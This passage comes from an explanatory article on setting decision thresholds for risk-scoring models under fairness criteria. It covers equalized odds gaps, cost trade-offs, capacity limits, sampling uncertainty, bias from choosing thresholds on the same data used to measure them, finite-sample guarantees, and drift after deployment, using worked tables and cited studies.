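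The formula assumes that a given score means the same risk in every group. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems during design, lists a single threshold as a source of bias when calibration differs between groups or when the same error costs more in one group than in another. Suppose a score of 0.2 means a 10% risk in group B, a miss costs four units and a wrong selection costs one. Selecting a member of B with that score costs 0.9 units on average, compared with 0.4 for not selecting them. An organisation should therefore check calibration in each group, especially near the threshold it plans to use.

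The next table applies the costs to the four-score example, where a false positive costs one unit.

| Threshold | People selected (of 200) | False positives | False negatives | Cost if a miss costs 4 | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Equal opportunity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 150 | 55 | 5 | 75 | 60 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 125 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
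| 0.7 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 225 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If a miss costs four units, a threshold of 0.2 gives the lowest total cost, 75, but also the largest equalized odds gap in the table, 0.9. Raising the threshold to 0.5 cuts the gap to 0.3 but raises the cost to 125. Selecting everyone is better than 0.5 on both measures, with a cost of 100 and no gap. In this example, no rule that satisfies equalized odds exactly costs less than 100, even with separate thresholds for each group and randomized decisions.

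Selecting everyone makes the model pointless. Testing a whole population is a good policy only when the costs justify it, which here means a miss must cost at least nine times as much as a false positive. Selecting everyone satisfies equalized odds at any cost ratio, and so does selecting no one, which costs 400.

The gap of 0.9 at a threshold of 0.2 comes entirely from false positives, so its importance depends on how much harm a false positive does. The TPR gap is just 0.1. If the test is a blood sample, a false positive does little harm, and the TPR gap is the measure that matters. A threshold of 0.2 then causes the least total harm and has the smallest TPR gap of any threshold that flags some patients but not all. If the test is a biopsy, the clinic should doubt its estimate that a miss is only four times as bad as a false positive.

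One way to use such a table is to set a limit on cost. If the clinic will accept a cost up to 20% above the minimum, the limit is 90 units, and only the threshold of 0.2 meets it. A real score has many more values, so several thresholds would usually meet the limit, and the clinic could choose the one with the smallest relevant gap.

### Capacity and limits on errors

Many organisations can't act on everyone above the threshold that minimises cost. If the clinic has 100 appointments, it should give them to the 100 people with the highest scores, because the benefit of testing someone rises with their risk. This puts the threshold at 0.5 and raises the cost from 75 to 125. With only 50 appointments, everyone tested is in group A, so the clinic finds nobody from group B and the cost is 225. A shortage can produce a large gap between the groups even when the clinic ranks everyone by their true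 risk. The clinic should report the cost of the shortage next to the gap, since adding appointments would reduce both.

An organisation can also limit the error rates themselves, for example by requiring a TPR of at least 0.9 in every group. Unlike a limit on the gap between groups, this minimum can't be met by lowering the better-off group's TPR. In the four-score example, a threshold of 0.2 meets the minimum, but 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95 don't. Selecting everyone also meets it, so the organisation needs a second limit, on cost or on the FPR, to rule that out.

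Limits on error rates are useful when nobody can agree on costs. A bank may not know how many refused customers are as bad as one default, but it may know that it shouldn't approve more than 10% of those who would default. The Neyman-Pearson approach caps the more serious error and then makes the other as rare as possible. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity*, add a limit on the TPR gap. They argue that policy can guide the choice of a cap more easily than the choice of costs, and report that several loan companies already use the Neyman-Pearson approach. Every cap gives the same rule as some cost ratio, so choosing a cap still implies a view about costs, but the bank doesn't have to state it.

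In the worked example, the positive outcome is repayment. In both groups, negatives have a mean score of 0 and positives a mean of 4. The scores for each outcome have a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 3 in group B. The four combinations of group and outcome are equally common.

| Rule | Threshold, A | Threshold, B | Overall FPR | TPR, A | TPR, B | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 2 | 2 | 0.138 | 0.977 | 0.748 | 0.230 |
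| Shared threshold, FPR at most 0.1 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0.100 | 0.922 | 0.682 | 0.240 |
| FPR at most 0.1, TPR gap at most 0.1 | 3.20 | 2.53 | 0.100 | 0.788 | 0.688 | 0.100 |

The cap makes the gap slightly larger. The limit on the gap then reduces it to 0.1, but almost entirely by refusing more creditworthy people in A. B's TPR rises by less than one percentage point because the cap leaves little room to lower B's threshold. At a threshold of 2.58, A's FPR is 0.005 and B's is 0.195, so B's defaulters already account for nearly all the false positives the cap allows. This is mostly levelling down, but an organisation that reported only the gap could present it as a success.

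Fan and colleagues also tested the approach on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, comparing men and women over 1,000 random splits of the data. An ordinary model had a TPR gap of only 0.016, partly because it approved 94% of the people who would repay, but it also approved 63% of those who would default. Capping the approval rate for defaulters at 10% raised the gap to 0.050, and adding the gap limit reduced it to between 0.021 and 0.026. The main drawback of the cap was lost business, because every version with it refused at least 70% of the people who would have repaid.

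### A low gap over a range

A threshold where the gap is exactly zero may be a poor choice if the gap reopens on either side, as in the spread example. Idemia's face search software carries less of this risk. A police force using a threshold of 3,500 could raise or lower it by hundreds of points without opening a gap, at least on photographs as good as those in the government's test.

To compare thresholds on this basis, an organisation can decide how far its threshold might move and find the largest gap within that distance. In the earlier example, A's positives have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and B's have a mean and standard deviation of 1.5. The gap is zero at a threshold of 3, but it reaches 0.056 within half a unit. At 3.5 the gap is 0.024, and it never exceeds 0.027 within half a unit, so 3.5 is the more dependable threshold. It also accepts fewer positives (7% of A's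 and 9% of B's, compared with 16% of each at 3), which the lender has to weigh against the smaller maximum gap.

Thresholds change for many reasons, including new costs and a shortage of staff. The scores can also shift while the threshold stays fixed, which has the same effect on the gap. If every score falls by half a unit, a threshold of $m$ gives the same decisions that $m + 0.5$ gave before.

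### How much of a gap is chance

An auditor never sees the true gap, only the gap in a sample. If the auditor measures TPRs of $p_A$ and $p_B$ on $n_A$ and $n_B$ positives, the standard error of the gap is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}.$$

Suppose the four-score groups are a test sample with 50 positives each, and the threshold is 0.5. The TPRs are 0.9 and 0.6, so the standard error of the gap between them is $\sqrt{0.0018 + 0.0048} = 0.08$. The 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.3 runs from about 0.14 to 0.46. To cut the standard error to 0.02, the auditor would need 825 positives in each group, which means testing 16,500 people per group if only 5% are positive.

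When groups are small, even a large measured gap can be very uncertain. In *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, a two-year study of people with unstable ankles, a shared threshold gave a TPR of 0.615 for women and 0.929 for men, which would fit 8 of 13 women and 13 of 14 men. The study reports an "EO gap" of 0.384 (95% interval 0.210 to 0.670), which is larger than the difference between the TPRs and so probably reflects the FPRs. Men and women almost certainly had different error rates at this threshold, but the interval is too wide to tell whether the gap is moderate or very large.

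The number of people in the smallest combination of group and outcome limits what any audit can find. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) proves that changing one person's data can move its measure of equalized odds by at most $2/(n+2)$, where $n$ is that number. If most combinations have 1,000 people but one has 8, changing one person's data could move the measure by up to 0.2.

The formula for the standard error fails when a rate is 0 or 1, because it gives a standard error of zero. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* warns that a few tiny groups with such rates can then look like the strongest evidence of unfairness. They can also look like evidence of fairness. Yao (2026), in *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball*, re-examined a model that predicts young players' injury risk, using public data that may be simulated. After Yao removed the two features that determined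 the risk labels, the model was right about 75% of the 200 test players. It detected none of the high-risk players in any group, so the equal opportunity gap was zero. Yao reported Wilson intervals, which behave better with small counts. If a model finds none of 10 positives, the Wilson interval for its TPR runs from 0 to 0.28, while the simple formula gives an interval of zero width.

Absolute gaps, like ABROCA, tend to come out too high in small samples. If the true gap is zero and the standard error is 0.08, the measured absolute gap is 0.064 on average. The signed gap does not have this bias.

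Auditors usually use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the equalized odds gap. They draw a random sample of people from the test data, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap. They do this several hundred times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* used 500 such samples and kept the number of people in each combination of race and outcome fixed. To test whether the gap differs between two thresholds, an auditor should calculate both gaps in every bootstrap sample and look at the difference between them, because both gaps come from the same people.

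These intervals treat the model as fixed. Rudoler and colleagues distinguish chance in the evaluation sample from chance in the training data. The first matters to someone auditing a particular model. An organisation that retrains every month also needs to know whether its data tend to produce unfair models, which it can't learn from an interval for the current model.

### Thresholds that look better than they are

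A team that measures the gap at many thresholds and picks the smallest will tend to pick one where chance made the gap look small. Suppose the true gap is 0.1 at each of five thresholds, and the measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.08. The smallest of the five measured absolute gaps is then 0.035 on average, about a third of the true value. In practice the team measures all the thresholds on the same people, so the errors are correlated and the bias is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. The same bias affects cost, accuracy and any other measure the team uses to choose the threshold.

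The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of people and measure the gap on another. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* compared thresholds in steps of 0.05 on one part of its data and chose 0.75 as the upper cut-off, above which the algorithm indicates autism. The true negative rate was 0.89 on that part and 0.84 on the other, while the TPR was 0.90 on both. Reporting only the first set of results would have given an FPR of 11% instead of 16%.

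The model's training data are even worse for choosing a threshold. A flexible model can memorize its training cases and give every positive a score near 1 and every negative a score near 0, in both groups. Almost any threshold then has a gap of zero on those cases, whatever gap it produces on new people. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a fairness toolkit, shows that several common types of model make no training errors on standard datasets with their default settings, and recommends setting thresholds on held-out data. Narla found the same problem with Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer. Using the tool to equalize selection rates reduced the difference in those rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the difference started above 0.2. In each of the other five, the tool did reduce the difference when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on held-out data.

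The tool increased the difference in three of the four cases where it started below 0.05. Chance could account for much of a difference that small, and thresholds that correct for chance in one sample add error in the next. An organisation should therefore check whether the confidence interval for a difference includes zero before changing a threshold to remove it.

A team needs data on three sets of people, one to train the model, one to choose the threshold and one to measure the result. If the team doesn't like the result and chooses another threshold, it has used the third set to make that choice and needs a new set to measure the result.

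### Guarantees for small samples

Setting a threshold so that the sample just meets a limit is risky, even without a search. If exactly 10 of 100 negatives score above the threshold, the true FPR is above 10% about half of the time. Fan and colleagues simulated a method that assigns a weight to each type of error, with the weights chosen so that the method met its limits on 20,000 cases. On new, smaller samples, it exceeded the FPR limit in 63% to 88% of runs.

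A safer threshold leaves a margin below the cap, and the bank can calculate how large it must be from the ranks of the scores. Suppose the bank has $n$ negatives and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The true FPR exceeds the cap $\alpha$ only if all $n$ negatives fall outside the top $\alpha$ of the distribution, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. For a cap of 10%, this is below 5% if the bank has at least 29 negatives. A larger sample allows a less extreme threshold. The bank can be 95% sure of meeting the cap with 4 of 100 negatives scoring above the threshold, or about 84 of 1,000. This holds for any distribution of scores, as long as new applicants resemble the sample.

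Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, apply similar reasoning to fairness limits. Their method sorts each group's positives by score and considers pairs of thresholds, one from each group's list. The ranks are enough to calculate the chance that the true TPR gap exceeds the limit, whatever the distribution of scores. The method keeps the pairs for which this chance is small enough and picks the one with the fewest estimated errors. With limit $\alpha$ and an accepted failure probability $\delta$, each group needs at least

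$$n \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/2)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

positives for equal opportunity. Equalized odds needs $\ln(\delta/4)/\ln(1-\alpha)$ positives and as many negatives. For a failure probability of 5%, the minimums are as follows.

| Largest gap allowed | Equal opportunity: positives per group | Equalized odds: positives and negatives per group, each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 36 | 42 |
| 0.05 | 72 | 86 |
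| 0.02 | 183 | 217 |
| 0.01 | 368 | 437 |

These sample sizes guarantee only that some rule meets the limit. Near the minimum size, the qualifying rules may accept almost everyone or almost no one, so a useful rule needs a larger sample.

In simulations by Li and colleagues with 1,000 people and a limit of 0.08 on the TPR gap, FaiREE's average gap was 0.028, and the gap was below 0.073 in 95% of runs. FairBayes, an earlier method that estimates the ideal thresholds and uses them without a margin, had an average gap of 0.117, and its gap exceeded 0.265 in 5% of runs. FaiREE was less accurate (62% against 66%), but FairBayes did not meet the limit. At a limit of 0.16, FaiREE was both fairer and more accurate. FaiREE sets a separate threshold for each group, which not every organisation is allowed to do.

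Estimating group thresholds from limited data introduces error. In *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) derive the smallest error that any method can guarantee with limited data. A fair classifier has to estimate each person's probability of being positive and, if the ordinary cut-off doesn't already meet the fairness limit, the two group thresholds. The larger of these two estimation errors determines how quickly the classifier improves with more data. Their proof covers only demographic parity, but they expect it to extend to equal opportunity. On the Adult census data, their method left an average gap in selection rates of 0.008 with 79.1% accuracy when the limit was zero, and 0.096 with 80.5% accuracy when the limit was 0.10.

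### When the population or the scores change

A gap measured before launch may not last. If only the base rates change, and the positives and negatives in each group otherwise look the same as before, the TPR and FPR gaps stay as they were. Parikh and colleagues made this point about gaps of zero, and Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove it for gaps of any size at a fixed threshold. Selection rates and precision do change. A group's selection rate is

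$$\text{base rate} \times \text{TPR} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{FPR},$$

so with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, a rise of 10 points in the base rate raises the selection rate by 6 points.

Recalibrating the model can change the TPR and FPR gaps even if the threshold stays the same. In the earlier blood test example, a threshold of 0.7 flags women who test positive but not men who test positive, so the TPR gap is 0.8. If the men's base rate rises from 32% to 37% and the clinic updates the scores, men who test positive score just over 0.7. The threshold now flags them too, and the TPR gap drops to zero even though the test is the same.

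Losing calibration can widen the equalized odds gap. Suppose that in the four-score example, group B's scores rise by 0.1, from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.5, perhaps because a hospital has started recording a symptom more often for those patients. A threshold of 0.5 then selects everyone in B, and the gap rises from 0.3 to 0.9, although nobody's true risk has changed.

Davis and colleagues show how this works over a decade. They trained their three models on operations from 2013, fixed the thresholds, and then followed 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023. The table gives the gaps between women and men at the start, as women's rate minus men's, with 95% intervals. (They report true negative rates, which the table converts to FPRs.)

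| Outcome within 30 days | Threshold | TPR gap | FPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 3.8% | +0.086 (−0.225 to 0.215) | −0.125 (−0.138 to −0.112) |
| Readmission | 8.8% | −0.138 (−0.222 to −0.073) | −0.114 (−0.131 to −0.097) |
| Pneumonia | 3.7% | −0.179 (−0.344 to −0.014) | −0.093 (−0.105 to −0.081) |

The models for readmission and pneumonia missed a larger share of women than men who had the complication, and wrongly flagged a smaller share of women than men who did not. The FPR intervals are narrow because nearly all patients are negatives. The TPR interval for death is wide because women had only about 8% of the operations and few women died.

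Over the next ten years, the FPR gap between women and men widened in all three models, and a gap between Black and White patients grew in the pneumonia model. When the models became less well calibrated, an automatic procedure recalibrated them on recent patients, six times for readmission, four for pneumonia and twice for death. This returned the gap between women and men to roughly its original size for readmission, slowed its growth for death, and had no effect on it for pneumonia. The procedure monitored all patients together, and since nine in ten were men, it mostly corrected errors for men. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They used a stricter significance level of 0.01 but tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests.

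*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) similarly found that, in lending, the equal opportunity gap between racial groups ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 across test years, with the largest changes during a simulated recession. An auditor who tested only in the year with the smallest gap could have reported one-eighth of the largest gap.

Changes in base rates often come with other changes. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* reports that a model for predicting prolonged opioid use ranked patients less accurately when applied to veterans, who had a higher rate of it, and that the differences between subgroups grew. A change in base rates alone doesn't change any group's ROC curve, so the veterans must have differed in other ways too. An auditor who knows only that base rates have changed shouldn't assume that Asiaee and Aryan's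 result applies.

A threshold that is fair at launch can become unfair because of the decisions it produces. *FairSense* (2025), a study of how fairness changes after launch, describes a lender whose approvals feed back into credit scores. A low threshold leads to more loans for people who then default, and each default lowers the borrower's score. If one group defaults more often, its scores fall over time, and the lending rule becomes unfair.

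An organisation can look for drift by measuring the gap every month or quarter, but with small samples many alarms will be due to chance. Narla proposes keeping a running total of the amount by which the gap exceeds 0.11 each period and raising an alarm when the total passes 0.1. A gap that stays at 0.13 triggers the alarm in the sixth period, and a gap of 0.25 triggers it in the first, so a slight excess raises an alarm only if it lasts. Narla has tested this method only on simulated drift in selection rates. The organisation should also measure the gap again after every retraining, recalibration or threshold change.

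### What to publish

The most useful thing an organisation can publish is a table of each group's TPR and FPR at the threshold it uses and at several others on either side. Readers can calculate the gaps between groups from these rates, but they can't recover the rates if only the gaps are published. The other thresholds show whether a gap is stable or changes sign at nearby thresholds, and what another organisation could expect if it used the same model at a different threshold. The government's test of police face search did this at five thresholds, but its value to the public is limited because the police won't disclose which one they use.

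Each rate should come with a confidence interval and the number of people it is based on. Readers should be able to check whether a TPR gap of zero arose because the model found no true positives in either group, as in the basketball study. If a group is too small for a meaningful rate, it is better to say so and give the counts than to merge it with another group or leave it out.

The organisation should also explain how it chose the threshold, including the costs or limits it assumed, any limit on capacity, the thresholds it considered, and whether it used data from the people in the published results to make the choice. It should give the date of the data and the version of the model, since a later recalibration can make the table out of date even if the threshold stays the same. If a lender treats a default as 4.6 times as bad as refusing a good customer, publishing that number would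 let applicants and regulators argue about it directly.
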